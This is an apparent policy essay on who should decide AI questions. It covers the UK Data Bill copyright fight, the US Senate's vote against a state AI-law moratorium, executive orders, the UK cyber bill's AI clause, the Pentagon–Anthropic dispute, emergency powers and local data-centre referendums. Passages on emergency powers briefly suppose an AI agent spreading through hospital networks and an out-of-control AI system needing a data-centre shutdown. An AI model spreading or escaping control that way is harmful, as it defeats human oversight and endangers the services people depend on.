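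Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told MPs on 22 May that 49D would give him a power without saying how to use it, so his successors might each use it differently. He wanted one comprehensive law instead. He also said he regretted announcing a preferred option, because it had made him look as if he had taken a side, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He told an MP that the bill did not mention AI or copyright, but his deputy, Chris Bryant, had added both to its formal title two weeks earlier, as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) shows.

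Several Labour MPs asked Kyle to take a reserve power that he could use if voluntary disclosure failed. Conservative peers later asked for the same thing. Baroness Jones, the minister in the Lords, replied that the government's existing powers were sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that ministers had spent a month saying they needed a new law.

By 4 June both sides were arguing about the constitution as much as about copyright. Jones accused peers of being ready to collapse a bill that carried out manifesto commitments, including new offences for intimate deepfakes and help for bereaved parents seeking their children's data. Kidron quoted Labour's separate manifesto for the creative industries, which promised to "support, maintain and promote the UK's strong copyright regime". She also pointed out, in the debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, that peers had not yet insisted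 on anything, so only MPs could bring about a double insistence. She said she would accept whatever the government chose to do next.

The Salisbury Convention did not clearly help ministers. Even if the whole bill counted as a manifesto bill, Kidron's amendments removed nothing from it and added a duty that no party had discussed at the election. Long exchanges between the Houses also had precedents. One peer, citing the Lords Library, counted 14 bills since 1997 that had begun in the Lords and gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong.

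The bill could have been lost, because it had begun in the Lords and the Parliament Acts did not apply. If both Houses had refused to give way, ministers would have had to start again with a new bill. MPs avoided this on 10 June by offering amendments of their own along with their refusal.

The next day Lord Berkeley, a composer, proposed a last amendment, which would have made companies disclose the works they had used unless they held a licence. Owners of the works would have enforced the rule by suing, so it needed no public money. According to Westminster Brief, the Conservative front bench wanted to end the exchange, Kidron said she would not vote, and Berkeley withdrew the amendment, saying "enough probably is enough". By then the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours debating the bill, over a fifth of that time on ping-pong. The bill became law on 19 June.

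Peers won five votes, but none of their text survived. They did get the government to agree to publish its report and an economic impact assessment within nine months instead of 12, to issue a progress statement within six, and to cover enforcement and models trained abroad in the report.

### What the government has done since

Ministers met their deadlines, publishing the progress statement in December 2025 and the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. The opt-out was no longer their preferred option. The creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected it, as SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) notes. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had also published its own report shortly before the government's.

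The report did not lead to a law. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage wrote on behalf of the culture committee that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it intended to take. She asked when ministers would open the consultation they had planned for the summer on digital replicas, such as AI copies of an actor's voice, and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, had passed 10,000 signatures, and the government had responded in August by promising to look at best practice on transparency. Kidron had roughly predicted this when she told peers that delay was a powerful tool in politics.

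### How often Lords amendments survive

In a 2008 study of government defeats in the Lords after 1999, Meg Russell and Maria Sciara found that the government eventually accepted about four in ten, wholly or in large part, including some important ones. That is a lot for a chamber that MPs can overrule. But a count of defeats leaves out the cases in which ministers gave way early to avoid one. Russell and Daniel Gover tried to capture these in *Legislation at Westminster* (2017) by tracing more than 4,000 amendments to 12 government bills. Ministers moved most of the successful amendments, but many of the substantive ones were responses to pressure from MPs or peers.

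By the first measure, the copyright fight was a complete loss for the Lords. A study like Russell and Gover's would count the government's amendments on reporting as Lords influence. Neither approach would capture the government's decision to abandon the opt-out, which was never in the bill. Peers probably contributed to that decision, though so did thousands of hostile consultation responses and a public campaign by well-known musicians. The research therefore supports only the claim that peers often change the details of a law and seldom force a government into a policy it does not want.

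### The US Senate and the state AI laws

American senators can do much more, because the House of Representatives cannot override them. In 2025 the House passed a version of President Trump's budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI but not mentioned state laws.

The Senate's first version tied the AI moratorium to $500 million in broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium, then agreed on a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July, during a 27-hour session, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

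Some Republicans opposed the moratorium on state AI laws because they valued their own states' laws or feared losing internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that others worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

The vote kept this bill from overriding state laws, and nearly 100 of them stayed in force. The Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, the House accepted it without the moratorium, and Trump signed it on 4 July. The "for now" in Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* was right, since nothing prevents another attempt and Trump later pursued the same aim by executive order.

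Senators also agreed less than the 99-1 margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the deal collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The 99 were not voting to leave AI to the states for good. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on a new federal framework.

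The US Senate prevailed on AI with one vote, whereas the House of Lords voted five times without success, and hardly anyone questioned the senators' right to act. Yet the senators had no more of a mandate on AI than the peers, because voters had not chosen them for their views on state AI laws. Their authority came from having to answer to voters afterwards. Even this accountability is unequal, since Wyoming's half a million or so people elect as many senators as California's 39 million.

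### Should an unelected house act when voters were never asked?

The main objection to peers acting at all is that voters cannot remove them, even if they block a law that turns out to have been needed. Opponents of AI regulation could also use the same reasoning equally well. A House that held up a data bill because no one had voted to let AI companies use copyright works could hold up a model-testing law because no one had voted for those particular tests.

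Peers may also hear more from some interests than others. Many of Kidron's supporters had an interest in copyright and declared it. One chaired a society that collects royalties for authors, and others were composers, actors or artists. They knew the subject well, and the harm they described was real, but the people who might gain from cheaper or better AI had no comparable group in the chamber. Delay could also harm others. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had voted for Kidron's amendments until then, changed sides on 4 June partly because he feared losing the deepfake offences and coroners' access to social media data.

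The Commons, however, had no better claim to speak for voters on this question. Labour had won its large majority with a minority of the vote, and its MPs were defending a policy that their party had never proposed. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative who has since become Lord Speaker, warned of an "elective dictatorship", in which a government with a majority does as it likes. Kidron also had substantial support from outside the opposition parties. On 19 May, 18 Labour peers and 67 crossbenchers voted with her, and only one crossbencher voted with the government, according to UK Parliament.

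The objection to unelected power is also weaker when peers do not have the final say. The Lords made ministers explain themselves in public four times in a month and then gave way. That seems a reasonable way for an unelected house to treat a decision that voters never considered, especially one that is hard to reverse. Berkeley said of works that companies had already copied, "we cannot get it back". The peers' request was also modest. Disclosure would have left Parliament free to choose an opt-out, compulsory licences or no change, with better information about what had happened.

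Insisting on 49F was harder to justify because it put unrelated measures at risk, though Kidron's promise to accept the government's answer made that risk small. If peers had meant to defeat the bill, the case would have looked much more like 1909.

Peers should therefore use their strongest powers only for a narrow class of AI decisions. They could reasonably refuse a bill that weakened elections or permanently handed public powers to an AI system, at least until voters had a say. For an ordinary regulation bill that no party had promised, they would do better to ask for an expiry date or a review. If ministers let frontier development continue without legislation, peers have no bill to refuse.

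### The Lords after the 2026 reforms

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to remove the remaining hereditary peers, who held about a tenth of the seats. The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act became law on 18 March 2026, and the peers' right to sit ended with the session on 29 April. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) explains that 29 of them have received life peerages, most under a deal that got the bill through the Lords.

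Removing the hereditary peers would not have changed the outcome of the copyright votes. The official list for 19 May 2025 shows 36 of them voting for Kidron and three against, so without them she would have won by 253 to 115.

The manifesto also promised that members would retire at the end of the Parliament in which they turned 80. According to Lords Library figures, 301 of the 715 life peers, or 42%, would be 80 or older if Parliament were dissolved in 2029. A Lords select committee proposed a more gradual approach in its report of 15 July 2026. According to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026), members aged 85 would leave first, from 8 July 2029, and the limit would then fall by a year at a time until it reached 80. The government said it would respond by the end of the year.

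These reforms leave the House's powers unchanged and its members unelected, but they may change how peers behave. Russell found that the Lords became more willing to defeat governments after most hereditary peers left in 1999, because the remaining members felt they had a better right to be there. A government that brings in an AI law nobody promised may face a more confident House than Kyle did.

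## Decisions taken by executives

Ministers and presidents settle many AI questions without a new law. They give orders to officials, write rules under powers that earlier laws gave them, set conditions for government contracts, and make agreements with companies and other governments. They need legal authority for all of this, but they don't have to win a vote in the legislature first.

### Ways to act without a new law

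An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal officials. It has legal force only where the president already has a power under the Constitution or an Act of Congress, and any later president can cancel it. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law written for the Korean War, to require AI developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Donald Trump cancelled it on returning to office in January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised. The cancellation is one of the few AI decisions that followed an election promise, though probably not many voters knew of the promise.

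British prime ministers can reorganise the government under the royal prerogative, powers that the Crown holds without any Act of Parliament. Burnham used them in July 2026 to abolish the science department, which had been responsible for AI. Pinsent Masons reported that responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and cyber security to the culture department. James Morris, head of the think tank CSBR, warned that the split could stall the government's cyber security bill, but the Lords began examining the bill in detail six weeks later.

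UK ministers cannot use the prerogative to change the law, even when they have a mandate. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an Act of Parliament before it could give notice of leaving the European Union, although voters had chosen to leave in the 2016 referendum. The judges accepted that the referendum had great political significance, but held that it had not given ministers the legal power to give notice without Parliament.

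Delegated power, the authority a law gives ministers or agencies to make binding rules later, is more common. In Britain these rules are usually statutory instruments, which Parliament can accept or reject but not normally amend. MPs went more than 40 years after 1979 without rejecting one, so a minister with a broad delegated power can be fairly sure of getting the rules through.

Executives can also shape policy through procurement. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order applied to government purchases, but a developer may prefer to build one model for all its customers, and the president's standards would then reach people who never deal with the government.

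Ministers also bargain with companies. On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with developers and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan did not give the terms. Ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and MPs can block ratification, but this does not apply to agreements that are not legally binding. If Burnham's Manchester Compact is not legally binding, he will not need Parliament's consent to sign it.

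Much executive action on AI needs no special consent. For example, Narayan extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software, after two pilots found and dealt with 1,352 of them across 18 departments. Nobody would expect a manifesto to mention this. The government does need special consent when it gives itself new power over people outside it.

### The British clause on AI developers

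The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), regulated organisations would have to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours and report more fully within 72. Data centre operators and some digital suppliers would also have to warn affected customers.

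The bill had been in Parliament for eleven months before ministers added powers over AI developers. In this table, the stages up to September come from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the date of the AI clause from Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and the last two dates from Business Quarter.

| Date | What happened |
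|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | The government introduced the bill in the Commons |
| February 2026 | A committee of MPs examined it line by line |
| 16 June | MPs finished with the bill and sent it to the Lords |
| 1 and 3 September | Peers examined it in committee |
| 12 October | Narayan said the government was considering changes on AI |
| 19 October | The government tabled the AI clause |
| 26 October | Peers reached the last main stage for amendments |
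| 24 November | MPs considered the changes made in the Lords |
| 7 December | Peers were due to consider the MPs' amendments |

Smith gives the fullest account of the clause's scope. Ministers would have broad discretion to inspect developers, require tests of their models, run their own tests and penalise companies that refused. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers under the bill. A developer in California could therefore come under British inspection because of a contract with a British power company. The developer of an open-weight model might not know that the power company was using it.

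The government's stated aim was narrower. According to Telecompaper, ministers wanted to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. They planned to set out the details in secondary legislation (rules made under the Act) after consulting industry. In his October statement, Narayan argued that AI was advancing fast and that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. He listed the reporting of near misses among the changes ministers were considering.

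Parliament had been asking for something like this since February. In committee Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed that incident reports should state whether a new kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive system was involved, even if someone had prevented the harm. The minister answered that the bill did not name particular risk factors, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported a similar complaint from senior parliamentarians. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" included language models and AI agents, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. The near-miss reporting in the October clause therefore looks like a concession to an argument the government had rejected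 eight months earlier.

Smith's criticism of the timetable is fair, though. Peers had a week to consider the clause before debating it. MPs had received nearly 40 written submissions on the bill, including from Microsoft, National Grid and the campaign group PauseAI UK, but all of them came before the clause existed. Two Lords committees that check bills for constitutional problems and excessive ministerial powers had already reported in July. Narayan had promised in a written statement to consider proposals with parliamentarians and technical experts, but MPs cannot question a written statement on the spot, and ministers tabled the clause seven days later.

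Smith expected the October debate to be the only real chance for scrutiny in either House. This was a little too strong, because MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. But at that stage MPs can only accept, reject or amend those changes, and they take no evidence. The bill was still not law by 5 December.

Smith also worries about the effect on British access to AI. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those delays happened before the clause existed, so they cannot show its effect, but they make it plausible that developers respond to regulation by launching elsewhere first.

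Judged by stakes and reversibility, the missing mandate does not matter very much here. Parliament could repeal the clause, and Labour had promised binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models. The bigger problem is how much Parliament was asked to leave to ministers. The government would consult industry on the detail after Parliament had granted the power, and MPs would then vote yes or no on the result.

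Clause 37 of the bill raised the same concern. It would let the minister use regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny that a code of practice must go through, and so to weaken the check that is supposed to justify giving the minister this power. Lawyers call a power to alter an Act by regulations a Henry VIII power. Clement-Jones proposed deleting this one in response to the Lords committee on delegated powers, according to the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).

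### What ministers still could not do

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November, a month after ministers tabled the clause. The committee found that the law still lacked, among other things, a power to obtain models before release, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. Nobody had defined which risks were acceptable, and nobody was required to check developers' safety claims independently. The law also did little to control what developers did with models inside their own companies. By Smith's account, the clause would narrow the gaps in model access and incident reporting where an essential service depended on the model. It would not obviously help with a dangerous model that a developer was still using only in its own laboratory.

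Several parliamentarians had wanted a power to stop AI systems. Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, tabled a new clause to the cyber bill before it left the Commons. The clause, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during a security or operational emergency. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted a similar power. Such a power would not solve the problem of Britain's reliance on foreign technology, because a British minister cannot shut down a data centre in Virginia. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security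 risks.

The committee recommended a package of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also thought regulation would have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology. That probably means more delegated power, so the committee's answer to slow lawmaking could add to the problem Smith complained about. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. A dedicated bill would take longer than an amendment, but MPs could examine it from the beginning and hear from the people it would affect.

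### The American order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, five months after senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He used several legal means:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden trade between states.
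- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and the states concerned would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies would consider similar conditions for their grants.
- Two federal regulators were to look at whether national rules, existing or new, could override state ones.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws but spare some, such as those on child safety.

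The order could not repeal state laws, because a president has no such power, and it can override them only if it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has granted. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, a March 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, therefore overstates the order's effect when it says the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. About a week after the order, New York's governor signed the law that Alex Bores had sponsored, and California's law on frontier developers took effect on 1 January.

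Each of Trump's methods has a legal weakness. The argument about trade between states became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. The argument about money has to overcome the principle that Congress controls spending. Federal judges applied that principle in 2018 when they ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that refused to help immigration officers, because Congress had not attached that condition to the grants.

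In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case offers a useful way to think about the order. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in 1947 and decided against it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the Senate declined to override state laws but did not forbid the president to challenge them, and a president may always ask a court for a ruling. Withholding money to obtain the result that Congress refused to enact is much closer to what Truman did.

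The order also had little visible public support. Schneier on Security cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

A year later, no Act of Congress broadly overrides state AI laws, so developers must obey them unless a court rules otherwise. The order may still have partly worked, because a state legislator might drop a bill rather than risk the state's broadband money, and no court will review a dropped bill. Democrats, who won Congress in November, can refuse to pass the law that Trump's advisers want. They cannot easily cancel the order, since Trump could veto the attempt, but the next president can revoke it in a day.

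### Questions that only a legislature may decide

American and German judges have each developed a rule to keep executives from deciding the largest questions alone.

The American rule is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court reviewed an Obama-era plan by the Environmental Protection Agency. The Clean Air Act let the agency set limits based on the "best system" for reducing emissions, which the agency had decided included moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held, by six votes to three, that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance needs "clear congressional authorization". The judges were suspicious because the agency had found the power in a rarely used part of an old law, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to pass something similar.

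Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress writes broad laws on purpose, so that agencies can respond to problems legislators cannot foresee. Her objection is especially strong for AI, because any law that names specific dangers will soon be out of date.

In February 2026 the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president could not impose tariffs under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. Only three of the nine justices relied on the major questions doctrine, though people sometimes cite the case as a triumph for it. Those three, Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, thought that a power to set any tariff on any country needed clear authorisation, even in an emergency. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but saw no need for the doctrine, because the law let the president "regulate" imports and did not mention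 tariffs or taxes. The three dissenters thought that regulating imports had always included tariffs, and one of them, Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the doctrine did not belong in foreign affairs. The case is therefore a firm precedent that presidents need Congress's authorisation to impose a tax, but it gives only weak support to any wider limit on their power.

American judges ask whether Congress clearly handed over a power. Germany's rule is stricter because it also limits which powers the Bundestag may hand over at all. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that parliament must decide essential matters itself, above all those that affect basic rights. Under the constitution, any law that lets ministers make regulations must also specify their content, purpose and extent.

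The leading German case concerned a new technology with a small chance of catastrophe. In 1978 the court considered the Atomic Energy Act and a fast-breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar. It held that whether to permit nuclear power was an essential question for parliament, and that the Bundestag had answered it by passing the Act. The Bundestag could leave safety standards open by requiring whatever the current state of science and technology demanded. The judges thought a fixed standard would protect people less well, because knowledge would advance. They added that parliament might have a duty to reconsider its decision if later developments undermined its basis.

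### A licensing rule for AI models

If the US Commerce Department relied only on existing law to require a licence for releasing any model above a certain capability, it would probably lose in court. The Defense Production Act supports requests for information, which is how Biden used it, much better than a ban on releases. The 1977 emergency law deals with foreign transactions, and export controls cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. A judge who accepted the major questions doctrine would add that the rule affected a huge industry and that Congress had considered many AI bills without passing such a scheme. Kagan's method would probably reach the same result, because the wording of these laws does not cover such a rule.

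Congress could solve the problem with one clear section authorising the department to license frontier models. In Germany, the Bundestag itself would also have to decide whether models need a licence, roughly which ones, on what conditions and with what penalties. It could leave the technical threshold to ministers, much as it tied reactor safety to the state of science.

The European Union, which now makes most of the rules on AI models that apply in Germany, has a similar principle in its treaties. In the AI Act, the elected Parliament and the member states chose to regulate models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risks, and the European Commission can later change that figure but not the decision to regulate.

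The British clause would easily pass the American test, because Parliament would be granting the power knowingly and with AI developers in mind. It would have more trouble with the German test if Smith's description of the ministers' discretion is right. British courts have no equivalent rule. They read Henry VIII powers narrowly, but Parliament can delegate almost any power if it says so clearly, so objecting is left to the House of Lords.

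Both doctrines restrain governments only when they act. A president needs Congress to license frontier models but can leave them alone without anyone's approval. Of the cases above, only Kalkar offers any check on inaction. The judges suggested that a legislature may have to reconsider an earlier decision, but they left it to parliament to decide when.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Sometimes the complaint is the opposite, that a company is making a decision that should be left to elected officials. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

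In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

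The government is right that companies should not run the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw a system during an operation. But a company that declines to sell for some purposes does not decide what the military does, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else or build its own system. The refusal would amount to a veto only if that company alone controlled something the military could not do without.

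The argument also justifies only part of what the government did. It supports walking away from a contract with unacceptable terms, as any buyer may, but punishing the seller for holding out needs a separate reason, such as evidence that the product is unsafe.

No party made autonomous weapons or AI surveillance a prominent campaign issue in the 2024 US election. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a Pentagon directive that the defence secretary can rewrite. Officials argue that democracy should settle these questions, which is a reason for Congress to pass a law on them. Anthropic's contract terms would then matter much less, because the legal limits would apply to every supplier and to the government.

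Even German judges give governments more room in defence. In 1984 the Constitutional Court held that the government could let the United States station new missiles in Germany without a specific law. Ten years later it ruled that sending armed forces into action abroad does need the Bundestag's approval. A legislature can thus control the most serious military decisions without approving each weapon. A rule that machines may not choose human targets on their own seems closer to one of those decisions than to the approval of a weapon.

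### Acting before anyone has agreed

Sometimes a government has no time to consult anyone. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, a minister who waited for a bill to pass would be failing at the job. Consent is impossible in such a case, so whether acting without it is defensible depends on how quickly and thoroughly the minister has to answer for the decision.

The most useful safeguard is to make powers expire automatically. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm, including by disrupting communications. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is away, it has to return. The Act might already cover some AI emergencies, but it would be better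 to establish its limits before one occurs.

American law instead puts the burden on legislators who want to end an emergency. A president can declare a national emergency and renew it every year. Congress has to pass a resolution to end it, and the president can veto that resolution. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. An emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. The British design is better for AI because legislators who want to keep a measure have to vote for it.

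A legislature's approval can come too late to mean much. Ministers made the first lockdown rules for England on 26 March 2020 under a public health law that gave them 28 days, not counting Parliament's breaks, to get its approval. MPs first debated the rules on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect and after ministers had already amended them. By then, voting them down would have caused chaos. A week seems long enough to get approval for an emergency order against an AI developer.

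Publishing the reasons is harder in matters of security. The cyber security bill lets ministers give directions on national security grounds. In February 2026 Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even the redacted directions, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer later complained that the minister had put it differently in a letter, calling the laying of copies before Parliament the government's "default position" (Hansard, 2026). That wording allows exceptions. A reasonable compromise would be to show the full text of every direction to a small committee of parliamentarians with security clearance, and to publish the fact that each direction exists.

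Courts can check whether a minister had the power to act and used it rationally, but they are slow and tend to defer to the government on security. Trump began using a 1977 emergency law for tariffs in February 2025, and the Supreme Court stopped him a year later, after the government had collected well over $100 billion. His replacement tariffs relied on a 1974 law under which they expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

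A minister who mistakenly pauses a model's release in an emergency can lift the pause, but waiving the model's tests, perhaps because a rival country is about to release something similar, may allow the release of a model that nobody can recall. Legislatures could therefore give ministers a fairly broad power to pause releases and a much narrower power to exempt models from tests.

Shutting down a data centre lies somewhere between the two. Sobel's amendment would have allowed it, and it might be the only way to stop an AI system that was out of control, but the same building may also store a hospital's records or process a bank's payments. A defensible version of the power would limit each shutdown to a few days, require the minister to tell Parliament at once, and let the operator go to a judge the same day. Parliament would also have to draft the power before anyone needed it, with more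 than a week to consider the wording.

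## Putting AI questions directly to voters

A ballot measure lets people vote on a single question separately from choosing a government. On 3 November 2026, the day of the US congressional elections, voters in 41 local contests decided questions about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Questions about the AI models that run in data centres are much harder to put on a ballot.

### How a question reaches the ballot

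Governments call some referendums themselves. Because they choose the subject and the date, they usually hold a vote when they expect to win, though David Cameron expected to win Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union and lost. In Britain, each national referendum requires an Act of Parliament. The United States has no national referendums.

Citizens can force other votes by collecting signatures. They can use an initiative to propose a law, or a popular referendum to challenge a decision their representatives have already made. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, used a referendum to challenge the council's rezoning of four rural residential plots for data centres, according to WCPO's *Wilmington voters to decide the fate of industrial rezoning for data centers*. MultiState, a government-affairs firm, counts 23 states that allow citizens to start ballot measures.

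Officials can still prevent a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a petition in Mason, Michigan, against a local data centre law that residents thought was too weak. The council repealed the law instead of holding the vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same law again at its next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre.

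Whoever starts a ballot initiative usually drafts it, and that can be a company. In California, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media each drafted an initiative on children's use of chatbots before agreeing on a joint text in January 2026. But many voters read only the short summary on the ballot paper, which officials tend to write. Britain's Electoral Commission tests referendum questions on members of the public. In 2015 it objected that a yes-or-no question about remaining in the European Union might seem to favour staying, and Parliament changed the answers to "remain" and "leave".

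Some ballot measures change the law and others only advise. In August 2026, 87% of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, said they did not support data centres, but the result did not bind the village (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership did not legally bind Parliament either, though few MPs felt free to ignore it.

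Most measures pass with more than half of the votes cast. Florida requires 60% to amend its constitution, and a Swiss citizens' initiative needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A high bar protects existing law. If Britain required 60%, 41% of voters could block either a ban on superintelligence or a law permitting it, so the result might depend on which one the government proposed.

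### The 41 local votes

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the measures by type for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

| What the measure proposed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | 5 approved |
| Ban large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | 12 approved |
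| Pause construction for six months | Maine 3 | 3 approved |
| Apply zoning rules | Ohio 2 | 2 approved |
| Require a public vote on large developments | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | 2 approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | Ohio 1 | 1 approved |
| Advise officials against data centres | Illinois 2 | 2 approved |
| Advise officials in favour of data centres | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | 7 rejected |
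| Rezone land for data centres | Ohio 4 | 4 rejected |
| Allow data centres on a particular site | Nevada 1 | 1 rejected |
| Uphold a council's outline terms with a developer | Ohio 1 | 1 rejected |
| Require closer review of large projects | North Dakota 1 | 1 rejected |

Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or eased construction. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a restriction. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three.

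Many of the margins were wide. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% advised the council not to approve data centres, and in Chouteau Township 83% voted against them, according to reports collected in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). In one of those reports, Mother Jones overstated the results by saying that voters outside Harwood had either banned construction or halted every planned facility, since nine of the 41 votes were only advisory.

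Early coverage also exaggerated the result in Ashville, Ohio. Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026) reported on election night that residents had voted to block a campus already under construction. They had actually rejected the council's resolution approving a summary of terms with the developer EdgeConneX. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* explains that only four of the summary's provisions were legally binding. The vote weakened the basis for negotiations but did not by itself make the campus illegal. Ashville had argued that no vote was required because its council passed the resolution as emergency legislation, but the Ohio Supreme Court rejected that argument, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

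The result of 40 out of 41 probably overstates opposition across the country, because most of these votes took place where residents were already fighting a project. People who are content with a data centre have no reason to collect signatures for a vote. Still, 76% of voters in the midterm exit polls opposed a data centre in their own community, so the local results are not far from wider opinion.

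### Trenton and Janesville

In July 2026 residents of Trenton, Ohio, petitioned to ban data centres by amending the city charter, in effect the city's constitution. They needed 128 signatures and collected more than 450, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Officials found 336 of them valid, but the council would not put the amendment on the ballot.

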